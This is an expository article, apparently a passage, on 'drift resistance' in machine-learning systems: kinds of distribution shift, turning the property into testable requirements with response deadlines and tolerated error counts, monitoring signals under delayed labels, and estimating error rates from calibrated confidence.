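# Drift resistance: detecting distribution shift within a deadline and automating the response

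## What drift resistance is

Drift resistance is the ability of a system that contains machine-learned models to detect that its data have changed and to respond within a stated limit on time or lost quality. A machine-learned model gets its behaviour from example data, so it works well only while new cases resemble those examples. When they no longer do, the model still returns an output for every input, in the right format and at the usual speed, but more of the outputs are wrong.

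A hypothetical model makes 1,000 decisions an hour and for months gets 4% of them wrong. Then the error rate jumps to 9%, adding 50 mistakes an hour. The servers are healthy, and the extra mistakes look like any other decisions until someone learns the true outcomes, perhaps weeks later. Testing before release would probably not have helped. The usual test holds back part of the collected data and measures the model on it. Holzinger and Colletti point out in *Drift Happens* (2026) that a model can do well on this test and still fail on future data, because the test cases come from the same period as the training cases.

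### How data change

Write $X$ for a model's input and $Y$ for the right answer. At time $t$ the cases that reach the model follow a joint distribution $P_t(X,Y)$, which gives the frequency of every combination of input and answer. Distribution shift, or drift for short, is a change in that distribution between two times $s$ and $t$:

$$P_s(X,Y) \neq P_t(X,Y)$$

The joint distribution factors in two ways, and *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts shifts by the factor that moves:

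$$P(X,Y) = P(Y\mid X)\,P(X) = P(X\mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

In covariate shift, the input distribution $P(X)$ changes but the relation $P(Y\mid X)$ does not. In concept drift, the relation changes. *Neighborhood density estimation using space-partitioning based hashing schemes* (2025) illustrates the difference with a person reading news. It is covariate shift if the supply of articles turns from sport to politics while the reader's interests stay the same, and concept drift if the reader loses interest in sport while the supply stays the same.

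Label shift is a change in $P(Y)$, the frequency of each answer, while $P(X\mid Y)$ stays fixed. Suppose 80% of people with an illness have a fever, as do 10% of people without it. When 5% of patients have the illness, a patient with a fever has about a 30% chance of having it. If an epidemic raises the share of ill patients to 20%, that chance rises to 67%, even though the fever rate in each group is unchanged. Label shift therefore usually changes $P(Y\mid X)$ too, so the types of shift overlap.

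Covariate shift and concept drift can also occur together. Holzinger and Colletti trained models on 37,921 American yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013 and found that accuracy fell across the decades in a way that fits both.

Papers use the terms for drift and shift inconsistently. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution. *CaDrift* (2026) divides concept drift into "real" drift, where $P(Y\mid X)$ changes, and "virtual" drift, where only $P(X)$ changes, and gives "distributional shift" as a synonym for real drift alone. In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026), covariate shift corresponds to "exogenous drift". It is least confusing to use "distribution shift" for any change in the joint distribution and "concept drift" for a change in the relation between inputs and correct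 answers.

The speed of a shift matters as well as its type, because a deadline has to be counted from a particular moment. A sudden shift has such a moment, since a new distribution replaces the old one in a single step. In a gradual shift, the two distributions coexist for a while, and a growing share of cases comes from the new one. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* uses "incremental" only for a distribution that changes continuously, with no distinct before and after. If the example model's error rate rose from 4% to 9% by 0.05 percentage points an hour, each hour would look much like the one before, but the rise would take 100 hours and produce about 2,500 extra errors in that time.

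Recurring change brings back an earlier distribution, as the seasons do. A team that kept last winter's data can prepare for the next winter.

### Harmful and harmless shift

Many shifts need no response. Suppose the example model handles two groups of cases in equal numbers, with an error rate of 2% in one and 6% in the other, or 4% overall. The overall rate falls to 2% if the harder group disappears and rises to 6% if the easier group does. The inputs move equally far in both cases, so a monitor that compares only inputs would raise the same alarm.

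Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a warning should fire only on harmful shifts, because benign ones don't require retraining or a human expert's intervention. They measure harm by risk, the expected loss per decision, which equals the error rate if each mistake counts as one point of loss. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) counts a shift as harmful when it raises risk excessively above $R_0$, the risk under the original conditions. The system's owner has to choose how large an increase is excessive. With $R_0$ at 4% and a margin of two percentage points, losing the easier group raises risk exactly to the 6% limit, and the jump to 9% is well past it.

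A requirement that error stay below 6% is largely incomplete unless it names the period over which error is averaged. The same paper uses a running risk, the average over all time steps since monitoring began. If error held at 4% for 1,000 hours and then jumped to 9%, that average would take another 667 hours, about four weeks, to rise above 6%. An average over the latest few hours would pass 6% almost at once.

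Concept drift is the type of drift most likely to do harm, but it can also improve a model's performance. Suppose a lender's model approves a group of applicants of whom 80% repay, so it is wrong about 20% of them. If the economy improves and 90% repay, $P(Y\mid X)$ has changed and the model's error on this group has halved. *Evolvability of Machine Learning-based Systems*, by Leest, Gerostathopoulos and Raibulet, therefore goes too far when it claims that concept drift always degrades performance.

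### From a name to a measurable quality

Software architects make such a property testable by treating it as a quality attribute. Len Bass, Paul Clements and Rick Kazman define a quality attribute as "a measurable or testable property of a system" that indicates how well the system serves its stakeholders beyond its basic function. arc42, best known for its template for documenting software architecture, quotes this definition from their textbook. Quality attributes include availability, which concerns the running system, and modifiability, which concerns its development.

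The requirement "the system shall cope with drift" names an attribute but is too vague to test. Architects therefore write quality scenarios, which specify an event, the conditions under which it occurs, and a measurable response. People who disagree about whether a system copes with drift can then run the scenario and check the result.

The term "drift resistance" was first used as the name of such an attribute in March 2026, in *RAD-AI* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026). *RAD-AI* extends the documentation schemes arc42 and C4 to systems with AI components. In a list of differences between these systems and traditional software, it includes fairness, explainability and drift resistance among the "first-class concerns" that documentation templates lack. The term appears only once in the paper, without a definition or a metric.

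Larsen and Moghaddam come closest to a metric in a sample scenario, where downstream components must switch to fallback behaviour within 2 hours when three or more input features shift by over two standard deviations for more than 12 hours. This requirement is testable, but it is triggered by a shift in inputs, which may be harmless. In their evaluation, six practitioners rated how well the templates cover the documentation duties of the EU's AI Act. The mean rating for arc42 rose from about 36% to 93% with the extensions, but these ratings don't measure how any system behaves under drift.

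*Agent Drift* (January 2026) had already used "drift resistance" in another sense. It examines which designs are associated with drift resistance in groups of language-model agents over long interactions, and reports that explicit long-term memory was associated with steadier behaviour. Drift in this sense is a change in the agents' own behaviour, which can occur without any change in the outside data.

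The architects' term needs two quantities to become a requirement. The response deadline is the longest time allowed between the onset of a shift and the moment a protective response takes effect. The degradation tolerance is the largest loss of quality, momentary or accumulated, that the owner accepts before the response takes effect. A system is drift resistant for a given kind of harmful shift if it detects the shift and responds within both limits. No standard defines the term this way, but this definition has the advantage that a system can fail to meet it.

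For an accumulated loss, let the shift begin at time 0 and the response take effect at time $T$. With $n$ decisions an hour, a deadline $D$ and a tolerance of $L$ extra errors, the two conditions are

$$T \le D \qquad\text{and}\qquad n\int_0^T (R_t - R_0)\,dt \le L$$

In the example, the integral grows by 50 errors an hour, so a tolerance of 300 extra errors runs out after 6 hours, before an 8-hour deadline. If traffic were only 100 decisions an hour, the tolerance would last 60 hours and the deadline would come first.

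*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes maintenance under drift as a control loop. Monitors estimate how far the system has moved from the conditions under which its builders validated it, and a controller chooses whether to continue, retrain, roll back to an earlier version, switch to a fallback or escalate. Any of the last four, not only retraining, may protect users if it works and comes in time, but time is often short. According to Larsen and Moghaddam, Uber's drift detection system, D3, cut the time to detection from 45 days to 2. For the example model, that would reduce the extra errors before detection from 54,000 to 2,400, but two days is still far longer than a six-hour limit.

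### Robustness, evolvability and resilience

A robust model withstands a change without anyone having to act. Holzinger and Colletti measure this by training a model on all data up to some period, leaving it unchanged, and testing it on every later period. The models that were most accurate on their own period lost accuracy fastest, because they relied on localized, highly discriminative features, which are often the ones that change most over time. Frozen pretrained encoders, which are networks trained beforehand on large general datasets and then left unaltered, started out less accurate but declined more gradually. A team that picks its model by accuracy on held-back data may therefore pick the one that will lose accuracy fastest.

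Robustness gives more time to respond to a shift. If the example model's error rose to 5% instead of 9% under the same shift, it would make 10 extra errors an hour, and the tolerance of 300 would last 30 hours. The tolerance would still run out if nobody noticed the shift.

Evolvability is how easily people can change the system. Leest and colleagues treat it as a question of when and how to retrain or update a model. In their method, people who know the domain describe the drifts they foresee, rate the severity, speed, duration and recurrence of each as low, medium or high, and compare the profile with candidate tactics such as regular retraining on recent data. This makes a good response possible but doesn't ensure that it comes in time, because a team that can retrain in an hour gains little if it learns of the shift after 45 days.

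Leest and colleagues regard false alarms as inevitable with automated detection, and warn that a drastic automatic response may take a viable model out of service. A short deadline makes designers more likely to choose such responses, so a requirement for drift resistance that doesn't address false alarms encourages them to build a system that reacts to every apparent shift.

In engineering, resilience commonly means recovery after damage. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026), from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University, defines it more broadly to include the ability to provide and maintain an acceptable level of service during technical trouble. Under the narrower definition, the example system would be resilient if it returned to a 4% error rate after 30 days, even though it would have made 36,000 extra errors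 by then.

### What the existing quality models contain

ISO/IEC 25059 is the international standard that adapts the general software quality model to AI systems. The current edition, published in June 2023, has no clause headed "drift", but two of its attributes, robustness and functional adaptability, are close to drift resistance (ISO, 2023). In the preceding draft, ISO (2022) described robustness as the ability to maintain functional correctness "under any circumstances", including unseen and invalid inputs, and functional adaptability as a system's ability to adapt itself to a changing environment. A system that switches between classification models in response to events would qualify as adaptable even if it never learned anything new. ISO also cautioned in the draft that more adaptability is not always better, since a system can reinforce its own earlier bad choices.

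Neither description includes a time limit. The standard does refer to time in its definition of intervenability, the degree to which an operator can step in "in a timely manner" to prevent harm, but users must decide what counts as timely.

A second edition is in preparation but changes little about drift. The draft, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), adds environmental sustainability and a separate model for AI services, but its table of product qualities has no entry for drift. ISO lists voting on that draft as closed. According to arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, the project had reached a final draft by September 2026 but had not yet replaced the 2023 edition.

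The SEI model has no attribute for drift either, because it includes only attributes that a developer can test on the machine-learning component alone, meaning the model with its data pipeline and any post-processing. Lewis and colleagues began with 163 attributes from three standards and two earlier studies and ended with 30 in seven categories. They criticise ISO/IEC 25059 for mixing component-level attributes with others that only a whole system can exhibit. Their scheme treats drift as a condition that a separate component monitors, outside the machine-learning component. The machine-learning component itself contributes monitorability (it produces data that others can use to detect degradation) and retrainability (the same process can generate a new version from new data).

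Practitioners seldom mention drift as something to test. Lewis and colleagues asked 22 of them which properties they test, or should test, in models. Drift came up twice among 128 answers, while accuracy and related measures made up about 19%. The sample was small and recruited by invitation, so these proportions are rough. *Architectural tactics to achieve quality attributes of machine-learning-enabled systems* (Indykov, Strüber and Wohlrab, 2025) draws on a much wider search. It reviews 206 sources and identifies 11 common quality attributes, but drift is also not among those for which it lists tactics. It does discuss real-time data monitoring, as a design decision that can improve reliability and accuracy but uses more computing resources.

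Under the SEI's division, anyone who buys a model or receives one from another team can require in the contract that it be monitorable and retrainable, and can test both properties on delivery. But the supplier cannot promise a six-hour response, because that depends on the alarm, the fallback and the people on call, which are part of the system around the model.

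## Writing a requirement with a deadline and a tolerated loss

Brower-Sinning, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation*, divide a quality scenario into six parts. For the example model, whose owner now accepts up to 1,000 extra errors, they could read:

| Part | What it names | Entry for the example model |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Where the event comes from | A change in the outside world |
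| Stimulus | The event | The error rate jumps from 4% to 9% and stays there |
| Environment | The circumstances | 1,000 decisions an hour, day or night, with true outcomes arriving after 6 hours |
| Affected part | What has to respond | The model, its monitor, the fallback and the people on call |
| Response | What happens | The fallback takes over the model's decisions |
| Response measure | How to judge the response | Within 20 hours of onset, with at most 1,000 extra errors |

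The choice of source determines when the clock starts. *AgentArcEval* (2025), a method for evaluating the architecture of AI agents, uses the same format and allows the source to be a runtime evaluator, a component that checks the agent while it works. This is risky for drift because, if the stimulus is the monitor's alarm, a system that takes 45 days to notice a shift and one hour to respond meets a two-hour deadline. The clock should start when the shift begins. In production, nobody knows that moment at the time, but the team can estimate it afterward from the outcomes. In a test, the person who injects the shift knows it exactly.

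The stimulus needs numbers, such as a jump from 4% to 9%, so that a tester can reproduce it. Nobody can test a system against the "high" severity in Leest and colleagues' ratings. A slow rise to 9% needs its own scenario, because a monitor that catches the jump may miss the rise.

The environment should include a broken monitor. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns AI systems that act in the physical world, says that monitors can fail through stale information, service interruption or alert overload, so designers must specify what happens when they do. A monitor that has stopped raises no alarms, just like one watching a model that is doing well. The owner in the example could treat two hours without fresh monitoring data as an alarm.

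Brower-Sinning and colleagues turn each scenario into a test. The source and stimulus become a data set, the response and its measure become a measurement with a pass condition, and the environment becomes a context for the tester to recreate. They always treat the model under test as the affected part, which is too narrow here because the model does not detect the shift or switch itself off.

One of their example response measures can also be met by using a small sample, however the model performs. It requires the model in a hypothetical flower-identification app to recognise blurred photographs at the same rate as sharp ones, judged by a significance test at the 5% level. With 100 photographs of each kind, 4 errors on the sharp ones and 9 on the blurred ones would not differ significantly, although that is the same increase as in the running example. A requirement should state the largest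 acceptable difference and call for enough data to detect it.

Several modelling teams in one organisation adopted MLTE, the tool built around this method. They told Brower-Sinning and colleagues that they found more requirements with it and caught failures before production. The paper gives no counts and no comparison group, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

### The two-standard-deviation rule

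Larsen and Moghaddam's sample scenario has a trigger, a response and a deadline, but a system can comply with it and still leave users unprotected for 14 hours. Suppose a sudden shift pushes three input features past two standard deviations at midnight. The condition has to last more than 12 hours, so no response is required before noon, and the downstream components then have until 2 p.m. to switch to their fallback. If the features take time to cross the threshold, users are unprotected for even longer.

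In the running example, the system makes 700 extra errors in 14 hours. With ten times the traffic, it would make 7,000 and still comply, because the rule sets no limit on lost quality.

Some harmful shifts never trigger the rule at all:

- Two features move by five standard deviations and the rest stay put.
- Three features creep up to 1.9 standard deviations and remain there for a year.
- The relation between inputs and right answers changes while the inputs look the same.
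- The inputs shift for ten hours every working day and return to normal at night (if the 12 hours must be continuous).

Slow drift can go undetected even when the total shift is large. If the monitor compares each week with the week before, a feature that moves by 0.1 standard deviations a day shows a difference of only 0.7, however many months the drift continues. Comparison with a fixed set of reference data would reveal the shift after 20 days.

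The rule is also ambiguous about which standard deviation to use, so two teams could both follow it and build very different monitors. If the standard deviation is the spread of individual values, and these follow a bell curve, a shift of two standard deviations is enormous, putting the average new case above about 98% of the old ones. If it is the sampling error of an hourly average over 1,000 cases, the threshold is about 32 times smaller, and the rule might fire on trivial changes.

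The waiting period and feature count in this rule are design choices. The requirement should instead state what change the system must survive and how much loss is acceptable, and leave the team free to choose a trigger that achieves this. The 12-hour wait is still useful because it filters out brief disturbances that would otherwise cause false alarms, and the rule is only a one-sentence illustration of a template.

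In their case study of an invented city transport network, Larsen and Moghaddam also set a retraining trigger for one service, the route planner. Retraining starts when the planner's mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between prediction and outcome, exceeds 5.5 minutes for three consecutive days. This trigger tracks harm much more closely. It can detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, and it doesn't fire when the inputs change but the predictions stay accurate.

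It is also far slower. Retraining starts only after three days, and there is no deadline for putting the new model into use. The training data cover 2.1 million trips over 18 months, or about 3,800 a day, so at similar traffic about 11,500 trips would take place before retraining starts. One good day resets the count, so a service whose daily errors repeat as 9, 9 and 5.4 minutes would never retrain, although its average error would be 7.8 minutes.

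The fallback rule could limit the damage while retraining repairs the model. But if only the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, the fallback rule doesn't trigger, and users have no protection during the three days.

### Dividing up the time

The time $T$ from the onset of a shift to a working response has four parts, which together must fit within the deadline $D$:

$$T = T_{\text{data}} + T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{activate}} \le D$$

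The terms are the wait for the data or true outcomes the monitor needs, the time to raise an alarm once they start to arrive, the time to choose a response, and the time to put it into effect.

When traffic varies, the accumulated loss has to be summed hour by hour. With $n_h$ decisions in hour $h$, an error rate of $R_h$ in that hour and a normal rate of $R_0$, the tolerance $L$ requires

$$\sum_{h=1}^{T} n_h\,(R_h - R_0) \le L$$

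When traffic is steady at $n$ and the error rate jumps once to $R_1$, this gives the longest permissible exposure:

$$T_{\max} = \frac{L}{n\,(R_1-R_0)} = \frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000 \times (0.09-0.04)} = 20 \text{ hours}$$

The owner sets the deadline at 20 hours and splits it:

| Stage | Hours | Extra errors by the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| True outcomes arrive | 6 | 300 |
| The monitor detects the shift | 8 | 700 |
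| Someone decides on the response | 2 | 800 |
| The fallback takes over | 4 | 1,000 |

The durations of the first two stages add up even though outcomes keep arriving. The first decision made after the shift gets its outcome at hour 6. By hour 14, the monitor has the outcomes of all decisions from the first 8 hours, about 8,000, with about 720 errors instead of the usual 320. Decisions from the latest 6 hours have no outcomes yet.

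This split leaves no reserve, so an overrun at any stage breaks the deadline unless another stage finishes early. The first stage is often the biggest risk. A lender may wait months to learn whether a borrower defaults, and by then, as the Hindustan Times' *AI lending trap* points out, it may already have issued a generation of loans. If outcomes took 30 days to arrive in the running example, no detector that relied on them could meet the 20-hour deadline. The owner would need an earlier signal or a much larger tolerance.

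A contract that requires monitorability, as Lewis and colleagues define it, should also specify how soon the monitoring data must arrive, because a component that exports its logs once a day can delay detection by up to 24 hours.

Detection takes time because a monitor needs enough cases. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares detectors on collections of aerial and satellite images, and finds that detection rates generally improve as the window, the number of images examined together, grows. The Cramér–von Mises test had high detection rates even at the smallest window in the study, while other methods needed more images to become reliable. At 1,000 decisions an hour, a window of 4,000 takes four hours to fill, so the deadline has to allow for that wait as well as the computing time.

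The scenario should state the proportion of shifts that the monitor must detect within the detection share, such as 95% of shifts of this size. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* measures speed by the average time to alarm, which is useful for comparing monitors but doesn't show how often a monitor will overrun its share. Suppose the monitor has the same chance of raising the alarm in every hour that the shift lasts. If its average delay were 8 hours, it would overrun an 8-hour share in more than a third of cases. To stay within 8 hours 95% of the time, the average would have to be about 2.7 hours. The scenario also needs a limit on false alarms, because how fast a monitor can be depends on how many of them the owner will accept.

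Two hours for a decision is enough only if somebody is available to make it. If only office staff can approve the fallback, an alarm at 5 p.m. on Friday waits until 9 a.m. on Monday, and the model makes another 3,200 extra errors. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that every monitored condition name the authority responsible for confirming or resolving the event, along with the threshold, response and deadline. According to the Hindustan Times piece, draft guidance that the Reserve Bank of India released in June 2026 would similarly require lenders to be able to switch a model off.

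Activation is the easiest stage to get wrong when writing the requirement. Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that a fallback is not a control if the firm has documented it but not resourced it, and that human oversight counts only if people are available, still know how to do the work and practise it. In the running example, if a manual decision takes five minutes, replacing the model completely takes 83 people working at once. A simple set of rules, or manual review of only the riskiest cases, is a more realistic fallback. Retraining would count as the protective response only if the new model could be in use within the same four hours.

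A fallback rarely eliminates all the extra errors. If it gets 7% of decisions wrong, it causes 30 extra errors an hour, or 3,600 over five days of repair work, which is more than three times the original tolerance. The owner should set a second limit for the time spent in fallback. Otherwise a team could meet the 20-hour deadline and still leave people with the inferior service for months.

A deadline calculated for one shift is also too long if the shift is worse or the system makes more decisions per hour. If the error rate jumped to 14%, the system would reach the same limit of 1,000 extra errors in 10 hours. With the original jump but 2,500 decisions an hour, it would reach the limit in 8 hours.

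Slow drift leaves more time to respond but makes the deadline harder to see. If the error rate rises from 4% by 0.05 percentage points an hour, the accumulated loss after $T$ hours is $0.25\,T^2$, which reaches 1,000 after 63 hours. The error rate is then about 7.2%, so an alarm set at 9% would come far too late. The error rate reaches 6% at hour 40, after 400 extra errors, so an alarm set at 6% would leave 23 hours for the delay in outcomes and all the other stages.

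### Setting the tolerance from harm and cost

UK financial regulators require firms to write down an impact tolerance for every important business service. The requirement comes from both the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat their customers. The PRA's *Impact tolerances* defines an impact tolerance as the maximum tolerable level of disruption, measured by a length of time and any other relevant metrics.

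Shelby proposes extending these tolerances from outages to incorrect results. His example is a credit model whose applicants change gradually as the lender enters a new market. The model still scores every application on time, but its decisions get steadily worse without breaching a tolerance that measures only downtime. He would have the firm define in advance when a degrading model counts as failed, and reaching that point would trigger the fallback.

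The proposal is sound, but the existing rules address more of the problem than Shelby suggests. The PRA lets firms add the volume or value of transactions to the time limit. HFW's *FCA publishes insights and observations on operational resilience a year on*, a law firm's summary, reports that the FCA praised firms for using harm thresholds and quantitative measures other than time. Mondaq's *Operational Resilience* describes new incident-reporting rules that take effect on 18 March 2027 and cover events that compromise the integrity of a customer's data. But a wrong decision delivered on time does not interrupt a transaction, and it is debatable whether it compromises a customer's data, so a firm that wants a limit on wrong decisions has to write one itself.

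Shelby gives no method for choosing the number, but the PRA's method for outages works well here. A firm assumes that a disruption happens, ignores its cause and probability, and considers longer and longer disruptions until the harm becomes unacceptable. For the example model, the owner would consider an error rate of 9% lasting an hour (50 extra errors), a day (1,200) and a week (8,400), and ask each time who would be harmed and whether the firm could remedy the harm.

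The law firm Browne Jacobson explains "intolerable" harm as harm from which consumers cannot easily recover. A natural way to set the tolerated loss is therefore by how many mistakes the owner can correct in time. Suppose the owner's staff can correct 200 wrong decisions a day on top of their usual work, and people can wait five days for a correction before they lose something they can't get back. The tolerance is then 1,000 extra errors. If people could wait only two days, it would be 400, and the model makes that many extra errors in 8 hours, two hours after the first outcomes arrive.

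A single count of mistakes is often too crude because some mistakes are more serious than others. Lloyd's Market Association's *Indicators of Harm* (2025) defines inconvenience as short-lived and without adverse financial impact, while harm includes financial losses that the firm can remedy. It ranks distress and threats to a firm's soundness above both. Firms can combine these grades with the percentage of customers or transactions affected. An owner might accept 1,000 delayed refunds but only ten wrongly frozen accounts. The FCA's *SYSC 15A Operational resilience* adds factors such as how vulnerable the clients are, how much money they could lose and whether the problem could spread to other services. It also tells firms to set the tolerance with peak demand in mind.

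A very small tolerance requires a more sensitive monitor, which will raise more false alarms. If each false alarm put the example system into its fallback for 10 hours, at 30 extra errors an hour, four false alarms would cause 1,200 errors, more than the 1,000 that the owner was prepared to accept from a real shift.

The PRA's impact tolerance applies to a single disruption, however often disruptions occur. A model that drifted every month and made 900 extra errors each time would stay within its tolerance all year but make 10,800 extra errors in total. A small permanent shift can also go unaddressed. If the owner treats only error rates above 6% as harmful, a model stuck at 5.9% makes about 3,200 extra errors a week without triggering a response. A yearly cap on extra errors, alongside the limit for each shift, would deal with both problems.

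Suspending a service is sometimes the right response. The PRA notes that continuing it can do more damage, for instance when a firm can't be sure of the underlying data. The FCA considers a degraded service usually appropriate only when its benefits outweigh the harm of staying closed until everything is fixed. If the example model were suspended, its extra errors would cease, but 1,000 people an hour would get no decision, and the downtime would count toward the firm's tolerance for outages. The owner should compare these two harms before an incident.

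### Harm that an average hides

A system can meet its requirement with an overall error rate of 9% while making far more errors for one group of people. Suppose 10% of decisions concern a group whose error rate jumps from 4% to 54%, while everyone else's stays at 4%. The overall rate is then exactly 9%. Over 20 hours, the group receives 2,000 decisions, of which 1,080 are wrong instead of the usual 80.

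A limit on the overall rate can miss the same jump in a smaller group. If the group makes up 2% of decisions, the overall rate rises only to 5%, below a 6% limit, and an improvement elsewhere could cancel out that rise.

The UK FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026) defines impact tolerance with reference to intolerable harm to "any one or more of the firm's clients", so a good average across clients doesn't make up for intolerable harm to one of them. Brower-Sinning and colleagues apply the same idea to their flower app, which must be right at least 90% of the time in every section of a botanical garden. If the garden had ten equally busy sections, a model that scored 95% in nine of them and 50% in the tenth would fail this requirement, even though its overall average would be 90.5%.

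Larsen and Moghaddam instead allow at most a 15% gap in predictions between districts for their transport service. A gap limit guards against unequal treatment but not against general decline, because the relative gap would stay the same if the error doubled in every district. They also specify no time period or response for the limit. A drift requirement needs a ceiling on each group's error or loss, plus a gap limit where fairness calls for one.

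Group limits are harder to monitor. A group with 5 decisions an hour yields only 40 outcomes in the 8 hours set aside for detection. On average, a 4% error rate would produce one or two errors among them, and a 9% rate three or four. But three or more errors occur about one time in five even when the rate is still 4%. The owner can wait longer, accept more false alarms or merge small groups, though merging brings back some of the averaging that the group limits were meant to prevent.

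A limit that looks fair can be impossible to meet. The group with 10% of the decisions might be given 10% of the tolerance, or 100 extra errors. At 50 extra errors an hour, it would reach that limit in two hours, four hours before the first true outcome arrived. No monitor that depends on those outcomes can protect the group in time, so the owner has to accept a larger loss for these people, find an earlier signal, or have a person check the decisions about them from the start.

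## Choosing signals when true outcomes arrive late

The 20-hour deadline in the running example is feasible because true outcomes arrive after 6 hours. For many models, they take far longer. Suppose a lender counts a loan as defaulted after three missed monthly payments. No loan can then default until about 90 days after the decision, which is 108 times the deadline. In that time, the example model's 50 extra errors an hour would add up to 108,000. A missed first payment would show up sooner, after about a month, but that is still 36 times the deadline.

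Customers report unauthorised card payments days or weeks later, and payment firms commonly wait 120 days or more before they evaluate a fraud model, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026). A monitor can use the early reports if it allows for the age of each payment. Suppose the example model screens card payments, its only errors are missed frauds, and customers report two-thirds of those at a steady rate over 10 days and the rest later. The owner's plan requires an alarm by hour 14. By then customers have reported only about 14 of the 700 extra missed frauds. That increase is hard to detect in the total number of reports, which is usually about 560 and normally varies by about 24 either way. But if the monitor counts only reports about payments made in the past 14 hours, it finds about 25 instead of the usual 11, a difference that is unlikely to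 be due to chance. The comparison becomes unreliable if customers start to report faster or slower.

Some outcomes never arrive. A lender, for example, doesn't learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid. *Orbit-AWARE* (Geng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem on satellites, where a model chooses which images to send to Earth. If the model drifts, it may discard the images that would have exposed its mistakes. The design therefore keeps a stream of images chosen independently of the model's scores. A lender could do the same by approving a small random share of the applicants its model would refuse, and accepting the losses.

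### What each signal shows, and when

Signals that arrive sooner usually reveal less about errors:

| Signal | Typical wait | What a change shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema and missing-value checks | Seconds | A data feed is broken | Any shift in valid data |
| Input distributions | Minutes to hours | Current cases differ from the reference data | Whether errors have increased |
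| Prediction distributions | Minutes to hours | The model gives some answers more often | Errors that cancel out |
| Model confidence | Minutes to hours | More cases are hard for the model | Confident mistakes |
| Estimated performance | Minutes to hours | The likely error rate, if confidence is still accurate | Concept drift |
| Small audited samples | Hours to days | The actual error rate, within a margin | Small changes and small groups |
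| Full labels | Hours to years | The actual error rate | Cases whose outcome never arrives |

A schema is the expected format of the data. If a supplier switches amounts from pounds to pence, the values still pass a schema check because they are valid numbers, but their distribution changes at once. Missing values are worth counting for each field, because many systems silently replace them with a default.

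Input monitors need no labels, but they can flag harmless shifts, according to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of research and practitioners' writing. The size of an input shift is also hard to interpret, because drift scores are not in units of performance (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, 2024). For example, an owner who tolerates 1,000 extra errors can't tell from a drift score of 0.3 whether the model has exceeded that limit.

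Input monitors can also miss harmful shifts. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, added noise to COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants. A detector that examined one feature at a time missed a subtle shift in age, even though the model's false-positive rate rose. They also found that feature attributions, which measure how much each input contributes to a prediction, could stay stable while performance fell. They recommend an audit whenever any of several monitors raises an alarm. This catches more shifts, but each monitor adds its own false alarms.

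Prediction distributions are easy to monitor, and they reveal some faults that input checks miss, such as a wrong model version in production. But 25 extra wrong approvals and 25 extra wrong refusals an hour would leave the approval rate unchanged.

### Estimating the error rate from confidence

Many classifiers attach a score to each case, such as a 0.2 probability that a payment is fraudulent. The scores are calibrated if they match actual frequencies, so that 20% of the payments with a score of 0.2 turn out to be fraud. If $S$ is the score and $Y=1$ means fraud, calibration requires

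$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s)=s \quad\text{for every } s$$

Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, use this property to estimate performance without labels. The calculation has three steps:

1. Use reference data with known outcomes to adjust the scores until they are calibrated.
2. For each new case, calculate the probability that the model is wrong. This is $1-S_i$ if the model predicted fraud and $S_i$ if it did not.
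3. Add up these probabilities over a window of $n$ cases and divide by $n$.

With $\hat Y_i$ for the model's prediction, the estimated error rate is

$$\hat R=\frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_{i:\hat Y_i=1}(1-S_i)+\sum_{i:\hat Y_i=0}S_i\right]$$

The first sum estimates false alarms on honest payments, and the second estimates missed frauds. Keeping them separate matters because, if 3.5% of payments were fraudulent, a model that let every payment through would be right 96.5% of the time while missing every fraud.

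Suppose in a normal hour the example model makes 900 decisions with a 2% chance of error and 100 with a 22% chance. The expected number of errors is 18 + 22 = 40, or 4%. Then the mix of cases changes, so that 350 of the 1,000 decisions have a 22% chance of error and the other 650 have a 2% chance. The expected number becomes 13 + 77 = 90, so the estimate rises to 9% within the hour, before any outcomes have arrived.

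The method also gives a range. If the scores are right, 95% of normal hours will have between about 28 and 52 errors. This range accounts only for chance variation, not for the effect of wrong scores.

Kivimäki and colleagues tested the method on eight public data sets, each with a part that resembled the training data and a part that had shifted. On the unshifted parts, the accuracy estimates were off by less than half a percentage point on average. On the shifted parts, the errors varied widely. On data about US colleges, accuracy fell from 95.7% to 87.9% and the estimate was off by only 0.05 points. On data from ASSISTments, an online tutoring system, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 58.6% and the estimate was off by 31.6 points.

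A monitor has to detect falls in accuracy, so the error in estimated accuracy should be compared with the size of the fall. In five of the eight data sets, the error was at least two-thirds as large as the fall, though Kivimäki and colleagues regard the errors as relatively small in most cases. The errors had a correlation of 0.96 with the calibration error on the shifted data, but measuring that calibration error requires the labels that the owner lacks.

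Białek and colleagues address poor calibration caused by a change in the mix of cases. The earlier example had two equal groups, an easy one with a 2% error rate and a hard one with 6%. If the model is 96% confident in every decision, its confidence matches its average accuracy. If the easy group then disappears, the basic method still estimates a 4% error rate, although the true rate is 6%.

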